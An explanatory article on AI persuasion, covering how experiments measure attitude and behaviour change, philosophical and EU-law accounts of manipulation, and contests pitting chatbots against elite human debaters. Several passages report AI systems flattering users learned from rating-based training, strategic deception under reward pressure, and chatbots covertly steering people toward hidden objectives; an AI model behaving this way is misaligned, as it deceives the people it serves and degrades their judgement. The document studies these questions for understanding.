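# AI Persuasion and Manipulation: How Capable It Is, Whether It Can Be Detected, and Who Controls Its Use

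## How persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, usually a chatbot, to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. The person it tries to persuade, called the target, might be considering a tax policy, a donation or a purchase. Researchers use "persuasion" broadly. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of the early experiments, defines it as influence that works through someone's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. This definition includes honest argument and a good deal of trickery.

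In 2026, a set of large randomised experiments found that chatbots shifted people's opinions more than champion debaters did in the same kind of text chat. What such a finding means depends on what the experimenters counted as persuasion.

### Language models and how people steer them

A modern chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns the patterns of written language by predicting text, often hundreds of billions of words of it. It writes by repeatedly predicting a plausible next word (strictly, a fragment of a word) and adding it to the text. Because the training text includes adverts, sermons and opinion columns, the model also learns the style of persuasive writing.

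A model trained only to predict text continues whatever text it receives. Developers then add post-training, which is further training that shapes how the model behaves. They may have the model imitate chosen examples, or they may reward outputs that score well by some standard. Prompting takes less work and leaves the model itself unchanged. Someone writes instructions in ordinary language, which the model receives before the conversation. The simplest prompt in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) instructed models to be as persuasive as possible, and another instructed them to concentrate on facts and evidence.

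The same experiments used a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations for which they knew how far the target's opinion had moved, so that it could predict which reply would move a new target most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. The target saw an ordinary chat. Here the reward model only chose among drafts, but developers can also use such scores during post-training to change the chatbot itself. Both uses require first measuring how far people's opinions moved.

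### One experiment, step by step

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual procedure for measuring persuasion. Participants read a policy statement and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 on three similar items, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a conversation with a persuader or to an active control, which is a similar conversation about something irrelevant (in this study, a chat with ChatGPT-4o on a neutral, non-political subject). Persuasive conversations ran for two to ten exchanges, with a median of six exchanges and 14 minutes. Participants then rated the same policy again.

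Suppose 800 people go through this for an invented policy, free bus travel for everyone under 25.

| Group | People | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader | 400 | 45 | 56 | +11 |
| Active control | 400 | 45 | 47 | +2 |

The attitude effect is the difference between the groups afterwards, 56 − 47 = 9 points. This is less than the 11 points the persuaded group moved, because people who heard nothing about buses also moved 2 points.

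Nine is an estimate, and a different 800 people would have given a somewhat different number. How different depends on how much individuals vary. Say the standard deviation of people's changes, a measure of their spread, is 20 points in each group: some people leap, many barely stir, and a few move the wrong way. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{400}+\frac{20^2}{400}} \approx 1.41,$$

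and the 95% confidence interval is 9 ± 1.96 × 1.41, or about 6.2 to 11.8 points. With 20 people per group instead of 400, the same nine-point effect would carry an interval from −3.4 to 21.4, which includes zero, so the experimenters could not rule out that the persuader had done nothing.

People often misread these intervals. The textbook meaning, which Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025) give in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, is that if researchers repeated the experiment many times, 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true value. An interval of 6 to 12 points does not mean that 95% of the targets moved by that much. With a standard deviation of 20, most targets fell outside that range.

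Published analyses add adjustments to this arithmetic but follow the same logic. The statistical model in the expert contest adjusts for each person's starting attitude and for the issue. It also accounts for the same human persuader talking to many targets, because twenty conversations with one debater are weaker evidence about debaters in general than twenty conversations with twenty different debaters.

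### What the control group takes out

Some people in a control group change their answers because they answered carelessly the first time, and others because the survey made them think about the topic. Some may also react to using a chatbot, whatever it talks about. This was a concern in *DeliberationBench* (2026) because six of its twelve policy topics were about how chatbots deal with people, and merely using one might teach participants something relevant. The study therefore had its control participants chat with the same models about travel. If they had done nothing instead, the study could not have separated the effect of chatting from the effect of the argument.

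The control group matters even more when the persuader argues against whatever the target already thinks. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) had the AI do this, and flipped the scores of everyone who began on the supporting side, replacing each score with 100 minus itself, so that higher always meant closer to the persuader's position. A fall from 80 to 60 became a rise from 20 to 40. Flipping is sensible, but it makes some changes look like persuasion when they aren't. A person who starts at 100 can only move down, and careless first answers near either end of the scale tend to drift back towards the middle when the question is asked again. After flipping, this drift counts as movement towards the persuader. A control group scored the same way also drifts, so subtracting its change from the treated group's change removes the effect.

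Even with random assignment, a comparison can be biased if different kinds of people drop out of each group. In the expert contest, between 3.5% and 5% of matched targets left before giving a final rating, and in two of the four studies, those talking to a chatbot left less often than those talking to a human. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the gap between AI and humans under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people, and it stayed above zero. In the *Levers* experiments, they replaced each missing final rating with the person's original rating, which assumes the conversation had no effect, and their main results held.

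### Asking the same question twice

Political scientists long avoided asking people to rate the outcome both before and after treatment, because the first question might alert them to what the experiment is about, make them feel bound to repeat their first answer, or reveal the answer the researchers hope for. But asking twice gives a more precise estimate. If the bus experimenters had asked only afterwards, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 30, the margin of error around their 9 points would have been 4.2 points instead of 2.8. They would have needed 900 people per group to bring it back down to 2.8.

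Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the two designs in six studies and found that asking twice gave much the same effects with far less noise. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a larger replication with 13,163 American adults and found that asking twice shrank the measured effects slightly but consistently. They still recommend asking twice for most purposes.

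If the design biases estimates of persuasion at all, it probably makes them slightly too low. However, the replication's experiments tested short pieces of information, party cues and changes of wording. None included a fifteen-minute conversation with a partner who was plainly arguing for something, where participants might feel more pressure to give the answers they think the researcher wants.

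### Ten points is not ten per cent of people

Papers usually report attitude effects in "percentage points", which can be mistaken for the percentage of people who changed sides. The same average shift of ten points among 100 people can involve very different numbers of them changing sides. Nobody does if they all move from 20 to 30, everybody does if they all move from 45 to 55, and ten people do if those ten move from 0 to 100 while the other ninety stay put.

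The average effect on attitudes can differ widely from the share of people who change sides. In the expert contest, the average attitude effect of a chatbot was about 14 points, yet 48% of people who began by opposing the policy ended up supporting it (with human persuaders, 24% to 34% did). Many opponents presumably started not far below the midpoint, where a small shift is enough to change sides. The 48% is also calculated only among initial opponents, and it includes any who would have crossed the midpoint anyway.

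The unit changes meaning again when the outcome is an action. For a petition, a rise of 20 percentage points means that 20 more people in every hundred signed. In the expert contest, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus, so the chatbot's effect of 21.3 points was an extra 21p per person on average, which could have come from many small gifts or fewer large ones.

### Plans filed in advance and people paid to listen

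An experiment with several models, a dozen issues and a long questionnaire allows hundreds of comparisons, and some will look striking by chance alone. Preregistration makes it harder to report only those. Researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses, usually in a public archive, before they collect the data, so readers can distinguish predictions from patterns noticed later. The plan can also fix the sample size. This matters because checking the results as they come in and stopping at the first significant one produces too many false positives, as Schubert and colleagues explain.

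Researchers who preregister a study can still run exploratory analyses, as long as they label them as exploratory. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran one in the first study of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* and found that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour did not go together. They then preregistered the analysis for a second study with new participants and found the same pattern, which makes it considerably more believable than either result would be alone.

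Most participants in these experiments are members of Prolific, an online service that pays volunteers to take part in research, at around £12 an hour in the British studies. Researchers screen them; the petition experiments, for example, excluded anyone who failed an automated bot check or an attention test. Participants give their own opinions, and some are clearly interested. In the *Levers* experiments, they could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average.

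Participants in paid survey experiments have already agreed to take part, and payment secures several minutes of attention that a campaigner or advertiser would have to win. The attitude effects measured in these experiments are therefore estimates of what a conversation does once it is happening. By design, the experiments don't test whether people would have the conversation in the first place.

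### Attitudes, intentions and acts

The petition experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes, intentions and actions separately. Participants rated their support for a real British petition, on a subject such as voting reform or the treatment of pigs, and talked to a chatbot. They then rated their support again (an attitude) and said whether they wished to sign (an intention). These answers committed them to nothing. Those who said yes could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive the organisation's emails and submit the form. Only people who completed these steps counted as having signed (an action).

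The chatbots raised the rate of completed signatures by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and by 19.7 in the second. However, the attitude ratings did not predict which version of the chatbot would collect the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

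The correlation of 0.05 does not prove that attitude change and signatures are unrelated. With only fifteen data points, the conventional 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. The eight strategies also produced rather similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The strategy of supplying facts about the issue is stronger evidence that the two outcomes differ, because it was among the best at raising support but produced the fewest signatures. The researchers also found that attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. This makes sense, because a supporter at the top of the attitude scale cannot move any higher but may not have signed yet.

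A ranking of persuaders by their effect on attitudes, then, should not be taken as a ranking by what they can get people to do. The acts measured so far are also small, either giving a signature or giving up part of a £1 bonus, and neither set of experiments measured voting.

### Ability, visibility and means

Changes in attitude and counts of signatures measure how well a given system can persuade people in a given medium once it has their attention. It is easy to confuse this question of ability with two others.

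The experimenters could measure an AI's ability to persuade because they had two groups, random assignment, and ratings from before and after the conversation. A target has a single conversation and no control group. The person whose rating on bus fares went from 45 to 56 cannot tell how much of that 11-point change would have happened anyway, and may not know that anyone was trying to persuade them. In the petition experiments, the chatbots had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and the targets in the expert contest did not learn whether their partner was a human or a machine. Outside the laboratory, the evidence is split among organizations, such as a messaging service that may have the conversation and a pollster that has only the opinions.

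Another question is who has the means to use this persuasive ability. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even an extremely good persuader still has to reach its targets, on platforms that other people control, and that the companies supplying the models can decide which positions those models will argue for. Records of what worked are also a resource. The researchers published only 24 example transcripts from the expert contest, partly because conversations labelled with how much each one changed its target's view could be used to train a more persuasive model. Jones and Bergen note that online marketers already test slogans against each other to find which work best, and that click rates could be used to train a language model in much the same way.

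## What separates manipulation from persuasion

A nine-point shift in opinion on free bus travel looks the same in the data whether the chatbot gave good reasons or played on people's fears. Jones and Bergen deliberately use one word for both, because a persuader told to change someone's mind will probably mix the two, and there may be no sharp line between them. Using one word is fine for measuring effects, but it doesn't help a legislator who wants to ban manipulation or a user who wonders whether a chatbot has manipulated them.

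### Coercion and deception

Coercion and deception are easier to define than manipulation. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She can argue that late shoppers mean more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff know what she is doing and can refuse. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she coerces them by leaving only one acceptable option. They can still reason, and the threat depends on that. If she only pretends to have the power to sack them, she deceives them, because they act on a false belief that she gave them.

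A lie is a false statement, whether or not anyone believes it, while deception requires someone to end up with a false belief. True statements can also deceive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes.

Definitions of deception between people usually also require an intention to mislead. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions, so Jones and Bergen drop that requirement and reserve the term "strategic deception" for systems that mislead selectively, when rewards or instructions favour it. A chatbot that invents a bus timetable is deceptive in their broad sense, but it would be strategically deceptive if it gave the wrong times only when its operator earned commission on taxis.

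### Five hard cases

Manipulation is harder to define because it can work without threats or falsehoods. Five cases show where the definitions come apart:

- A chatbot argues for free bus travel using accurate facts, all of them favourable, and leaves out the cost.
- A chatbot makes forty factual claims in ten minutes, when the target has time to check two or three. (Models that pack in more claims tend to persuade more.)
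- A chatbot praises its users' mediocre ideas because people gave flattering replies high ratings during its training, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. Nobody asked for flattery.
- A chatbot talks someone out of a conspiracy belief, as several have done in experiments, with evidence about the particular details that convinced them.
- An insurer's advertisement, with a clear label, appears to someone whose searches suggest a private fear of cancer.

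### What philosophers have proposed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Taken literally, the idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits little besides subliminal advertising as people imagine it working. Someone being guilt-tripped, for example, is still deliberating. Loosening the idea to cover any non-rational influence makes it far too broad, since it would then include gruesome pictures on cigarette packets and wearing a suit to a job interview. Some philosophers therefore hold that manipulation damages reasoning instead of bypassing it. Massimo Renzo argues that the manipulator exploits the target's ability to respond to reasons and turns it against them. This version suits chatbots better, since a conversation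 normally influences people through what they think about it. However, the account still has to specify which kinds of reason (moral, prudential, subjective, objective) manipulation interferes with.

On the trickery account, which Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the decision. Noggle's followers disagree about whether the manipulator must think the belief or emotion is faulty, or whether it must actually be faulty. Iago meets both conditions, because he knows that what he leads Othello to believe is false. A language model may have no view on the subject, in which case it could meet only the second.

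Nagging involves no trickery, yet most people would call it manipulative. Accounts that treat manipulation as pressure explain this well. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, so that refusing is possible but awkward. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, which leaves open what it has in common with trickery.

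Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation is essentially hidden influence, meaning influence over someone's decisions that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and you give in when your friends parade them in front of you. By this definition they haven't manipulated you, because you knew they were trying to influence you and could take that into account when deciding.

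Guilt trips and nagging are obvious counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden, since the target usually notices them. Susser and colleagues reply that such a target either couldn't resist, which makes it coercion, or could have resisted and gave in for bad reasons. The reply is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

Their answer to another objection is more useful. Cass Sunstein asks what exactly has to be hidden for influence to be manipulative, and whether a health warning must explain the psychology that makes it work. They say it need not, because people can rely on reasonable assumptions about why the warning is there. The warning would be manipulative if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for it to get smokers to switch to drinking. By the same reasoning, whether a chatbot is manipulative depends heavily on what its users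 reasonably assume, for instance that it is advising them and not selling to them.

Other philosophers doubt that any single feature defines manipulation. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, with clear cases at one end and no boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often enough to identify what people object to in a particular influence and ask whether that feature is a problem.

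### Definitions written for AI

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides a chatbot's persuasive output into rational persuasion and manipulation. Both are likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Because these definitions depend on the output's likely effects, they require neither intent by the chatbot nor proof that anyone changed their mind.

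They rank the mechanisms of persuasion by how much damage each tends to do to a person's decision-making, whatever the result. Deception and openly manipulative strategies such as gaslighting rank highest. Flattery (which they place under building trust and rapport) and cherry-picking (under altering the choices a person sees) fall in the middle, and personalisation ranks lowest. They call this damage a process harm, as distinct from an outcome harm, which can follow even from honest persuasion. For example, sound advice to eat better could lead to an eating disorder.

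Carroll and colleagues offer no single definition. Instead they examine four properties that definitions draw on, and the flattering chatbot illustrates all of them.

Rewarding a chatbot for high user ratings during training gives it an incentive to flatter, because flattery pleases users and pleased users give higher ratings. In general, a system has an incentive to influence something when a causal path runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. It intends to flatter only if it makes sense to understand it as planning, or reasoning about, how flattery serves some objective. A system can have the incentive without the intent, because training may never have led it to the strategy, or because it flattered someone once by chance.

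Covertness is the degree to which the user is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, on the grounds that influence a person knows about and accepts is persuasion, and influence they know about and don't accept is coercion. (That stretches "coercion" to cover a good deal of nagging.)

Harm is the most contentious of the four. People change anyway, so measuring harm means estimating how they would have changed without the system and judging whether the difference is bad. A control group can help with the estimate, but the judgement depends on values, and people are unlikely to agree on it for political opinions.

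### The cases under each account

Pressure accounts cover none of the five cases, since nobody in them is penalized for refusing. They would cover a companion chatbot that threatened to end the conversation unless the user complied. The bypassing account, taken literally, also covers none of the cases, because every target is thinking about what they read. Renzo's version gives much the same results as trickery accounts. The remaining accounts differ on the cases as follows.

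| Case | Trickery | Hidden influence | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided true facts | Manipulation if the target ends up with a distorted picture | Manipulation if the target takes the chatbot for a neutral adviser | Manipulation if the selection hides what matters most |
| Too many claims to check | Manipulation if volume makes a weak case look strong | Unclear: the claims are in plain view, but their combined effect may not be | Probably manipulation |
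| Flattery learned from ratings | Manipulation only if the standard is objective | Not manipulation unless somebody intended it | Manipulation if it is likely to impair judgement |
| Arguing away a conspiracy belief | Persuasion | Depends on whether the chatbot's aim is open | Rational persuasion |
| Labelled advertisement aimed at a private worry | Manipulation if it inflates the worry | Manipulation if the person can't tell why they are seeing it | Manipulation if it exploits the person's anxiety |

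Presenting only the facts that favour one side can be persuasion or manipulation, depending on the situation. A barrister who does this in court misleads nobody, because everyone knows that is the job. An assistant asked for advice can mislead by doing the same, because the person asking may not expect a one-sided answer. Under the trickery account, what matters instead is whether the target ends up with a distorted picture, so an argument for free bus travel that omits the cost may not manipulate someone who already knew it. Neither account can require completeness, since every answer leaves something out.

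The verdict on too many claims extends a remark by El-Sayed and colleagues, who say that arguing in technical language the audience can't follow is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. A target who hears forty clear sentences in ten minutes can't check them all, and so also accepts a case they haven't been able to evaluate. But making more claims than the audience can check isn't always manipulative. A textbook does this too, and readers reasonably trust it because other people have checked its claims. The number of claims probably matters less than whether they are accurate and whether the persuader gains from the target's inability to find out.

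The accounts disagree most deeply about the conspiracy case. In another of Susser and colleagues' examples, your friends know that you plan to spend the evening drinking and that you worry about your weight. They secretly arrange for you to see accurate articles about the calories in alcohol, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues say that your friends manipulated you, even though you made a better decision by your own standards. On the trickery account, your friends didn't manipulate you, because your beliefs improved. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that corrects a false belief while hiding its aim is manipulative on the hidden-influence account but not on the trickery account. In the petition experiments, the chatbots had instructions not to reveal that they were persuading, so the hidden-influence account would count even their accurate arguments as manipulation, at least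 for targets who didn't notice the persuasion. Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation can sometimes be justified, but they count it as a harm that has to be outweighed.

People can tell from a label that they are seeing an advertisement, but usually not why it has reached them. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook denied that it let advertisers target people by emotional state. Susser and colleagues consider the practice, if it took place, undoubtedly manipulative, because few of the teenagers would have known why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment. El-Sayed and colleagues are less concerned about tailoring itself. Telling one traveller that the train is fast and another that it is better for the environment gives each of them a relevant reason to take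 it. They worry more about tailoring combined with a harmful tactic, such as fearmongering aimed at an anxious person.

### The European Union's legal test

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits one class of manipulation outright. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out, the prohibition applies only if all of these conditions hold:

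1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
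4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, add that there must be a plausible causal link between these elements. Under the guidelines, subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice. Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The law firm Freshfields notes that an effect need only be likely, or capable of occurring, when assessed objectively.

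*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a commentary on the draft law, proposed judging whether a system manipulates "purposefully" by its own behaviour, so that manipulation would count only if it was systematic. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports that the Commission's guidelines also don't require a human intention to deceive. Together with the words "or the effect", this means that a developer's lack of intent doesn't by itself exempt a system such as the flattering chatbot.

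The requirement of significant harm excludes much more. A change of opinion about bus fares will hardly meet it, however one-sided the facts or numerous the claims behind it, and losing a conspiracy belief is normally no harm at all. Flattery could qualify if it encouraged someone in a dangerous delusion. The insurer's advertisement probably falls outside, because under *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices such as lawful advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The advertisement might be covered if it frightened people into ruinous purchases. Much of what philosophers call manipulation is therefore lawful under this article, although consumer or advertising law may still forbid it.

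The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The Commission published its guidelines two days later. In 2026 the European Union amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744. The regulation's preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, covers two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The amendment did not change Recital 29.

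### What it would take to find manipulation

These definitions call for different evidence. If manipulation has to be hidden, asking the target can't settle whether it took place, because a target who noticed nothing may have been manipulated successfully or not at all. If the target noticed the influence at the time, that is evidence that it wasn't hidden, and so wasn't manipulation under this definition. Carroll and colleagues add that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking whether it changed them can itself prompt them to say yes. In the Facebook case, the evidence came from a company document, not from the teenagers. Self-reports are more useful if manipulation is defined as a form of pressure, since people generally know when someone is nagging them.

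Susser and colleagues also hold that an attempt counts as manipulation only if it succeeds, as with deception. Proving manipulation therefore takes evidence about both the influencer's intentions and the target's decision, which outsiders can rarely get. For practical purposes, they use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

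A measured change in belief is only part of the proof that someone was manipulated. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective, and uses shifts in belief to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counter its effects. The researchers can connect those shifts to manipulation because they gave the chatbot its hidden objective. An observer who saw the same shift in an ordinary conversation couldn't tell whether manipulation or a good argument had caused it.

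A definition of manipulation that includes intent is hard to apply to systems that learn from feedback. Carroll and colleagues discuss one proposal, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The flattering chatbot had alternatives, and flattery earned it reward. Whether it foresees anything depends on what it represents internally, which researchers can't yet determine reliably. Its developers wanted helpful answers and got flattery as a by-product. If manipulation requires a conscious plan, there may therefore be no manipulator, although users receive the same flattery as they would from a con artist. *Artificial Influence* (2023) avoids this difficulty for persuasion by not requiring intent. By that standard, Google's chatbot LaMDA persuaded one of the company's engineers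 that it was sentient, although Google never meant it to.

The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes a test that suits such systems better: manipulators don't care whether their method of influence reveals good reasons to the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey describes a related option, calling an algorithm manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. The question is then whether the developers checked for flattery and what they did when they found it. One could answer that from training records and test results without deciding whether a model has intentions.

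The mechanisms that El-Sayed and colleagues list are easier to look for, because many leave traces in the text. A reader with the transcript can spot a threat, a false claim of expertise or lavish praise for a poor idea. Cherry-picking is harder to catch, since the reader needs to know what the chatbot left out. The insurer's advertisement might contain nothing suspicious, because the evidence that it was aimed at a frightened person is in the advertising platform's targeting data.

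## Human-level persuasion and the contests with human experts

Whether a chatbot persuades at human level depends on which humans it is compared with. In the expert contest, elite debaters moved people's opinions nearly twice as far as randomly chosen crowd workers did. The answer also depends on the time allowed and the medium, since someone who is persuasive in person may type slowly. The outcome measured matters too, because the persuader who shifts the most opinions may not collect the most signatures.

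AI persuasion is human-level when its effect equals that of a specified class of human persuaders, in a specified medium and on a specified outcome. It is superhuman when its effect is larger than that of the best human persuaders tested under the same conditions. The best humans tested may be much less persuasive than the best alive, because persuasion has no rating list like the one in chess, and experimenters have to guess where to find the strongest persuaders.

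### Comparisons with ordinary people

The first comparisons used short written messages. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, text from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 shifted Americans' support for policies about as much as text by laypeople did. The researchers cautioned that political consultants might still be more persuasive than the models.

Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness*, from April 2024, made a similar comparison with longer arguments. For each of 56 claims, on subjects such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, and the most persuasive author received a bonus. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument. The human arguments raised support slightly more than those by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's most capable model, but the difference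 was not statistically significant.

That result is consistent with the models and the human writers being equally persuasive, or with either having a modest lead. Each model's score was averaged over four prompts, whereas a campaigner would use the best one, so the comparison probably understated what the models could do. Anthropic noted that the writers had no particular training in persuasion.

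In a conversation, unlike in a fixed text, the persuader can answer objections. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, recruited 820 Americans for ten-minute online debates against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent by 81.7%, compared with a human who lacked the details. Without them, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3%, but the confidence interval ran from −16.7% to 76.6%, so the experiment did not establish that GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human in that condition.

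A rise of 81.7% in the odds is smaller than it sounds. If 30% of people ended up above some point on the agreement scale after debating a human, a rise of that size would lift the share to about 44%. The human baseline was also low. People who debated another human moved, on average, 0.22 points away from their opponent's side on a five-point scale, perhaps because arguing their assigned side had partly persuaded them of it. Only GPT-4 with personal details about its opponent moved people towards its side on average, by 0.14 points.

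In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success, since people paid only to take part may not try very hard. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. For each question, the software randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was about 10 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers and 3.5 when it argued for right ones.

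Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about four by the tenth, a fall of roughly a point per question. In a much longer quiz, the humans might have drawn level. Quiz takers who had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less afterwards (60.5% of the time, against 72.6%), but they did not penalise human persuaders in the same way. In a second study, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, had no significant lead over humans overall, although it too was better at misleading people.

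Clark (2025) covered the quiz in *Import AI 414*, a newsletter about AI research, under the heading "Superpersuasion is here". However, the human persuaders were ordinary members of Prolific who had not been selected for talent, so the study supports only the claim that AI is more persuasive than motivated ordinary people in short exchanges.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the debate and quiz experiments. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. About three quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies, which ranged from short vaccination messages by GPT-3 to political conversations with Claude 3.7. Because the studies differed so much, the average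 doesn't show that models and humans are equally persuasive in any particular setting.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation, and found that conversations did better than single messages once they accounted for the model and the subject. But they estimated six quantities from twelve results, and they warn that such a fit may be spurious. Their search ended in May 2025, before the contest with experts began.

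### The competitors in the expert contest

Salvi and colleagues recount that an autonomous debating system from 2021 performed well but fell short of human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their contest between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. They published the results in June 2026 and revised them in November, changing the donation figures and adding a follow-up survey.

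The contest consisted of four studies. The first set AI against laypeople and debaters, the second retested the debaters after coaching, the third tested professional canvassers, and the fourth measured donations. The studies used six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the goal was to change attitudes, all the models were instructed to focus on information, the strategy that had worked best in the *Levers* experiments.

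The targets discussed ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and returning the Parthenon Marbles. The debaters, who were the strongest human persuaders, voted for the positions they expected to argue best, and every other persuader had to use the same list.

The researchers recruited four groups of persuaders, three of them chosen for skill or experience. They began with 132 random Prolific members. They then ran a separate tournament in which 1,154 members competed through four elimination rounds over three weeks, and invited about the top tenth to the main contest. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

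Most of these people had good reason to try. The four best in each class, apart from the random laypeople, won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. Someone half as persuasive as the AI would get £7.50. The first version of the paper gives these estimates for each class, in points:

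| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect over control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
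| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | About 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice, coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than every class of human, by margins far larger than chance would explain. Among the humans, selection made more difference than professional experience. The tournament winners were about 50% more persuasive than the average crowd worker. Competitive debaters, with years of experience, were only about a point more persuasive than the tournament winners, and the canvassers did no better than the winners.

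The professional debaters and canvassers may have been held back by having to type, since their work is mostly spoken. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, which suggests that seeing the speaker doesn't make a political message much more persuasive. But that research used recorded messages, and a canvasser who can watch someone's expression may gain more than that. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than the people they recruited.

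Every target was also talking to a stranger, so the AI's lead may not hold against people whom the target knows and trusts. Much real persuasion by text happens between friends, relatives, or doctors and their patients, and the relationship can make these messages unusually effective. The targets had volunteered for paid conversations, and people who would never do so may react differently to human or AI persuaders.

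### Looking for a human who beat the machine

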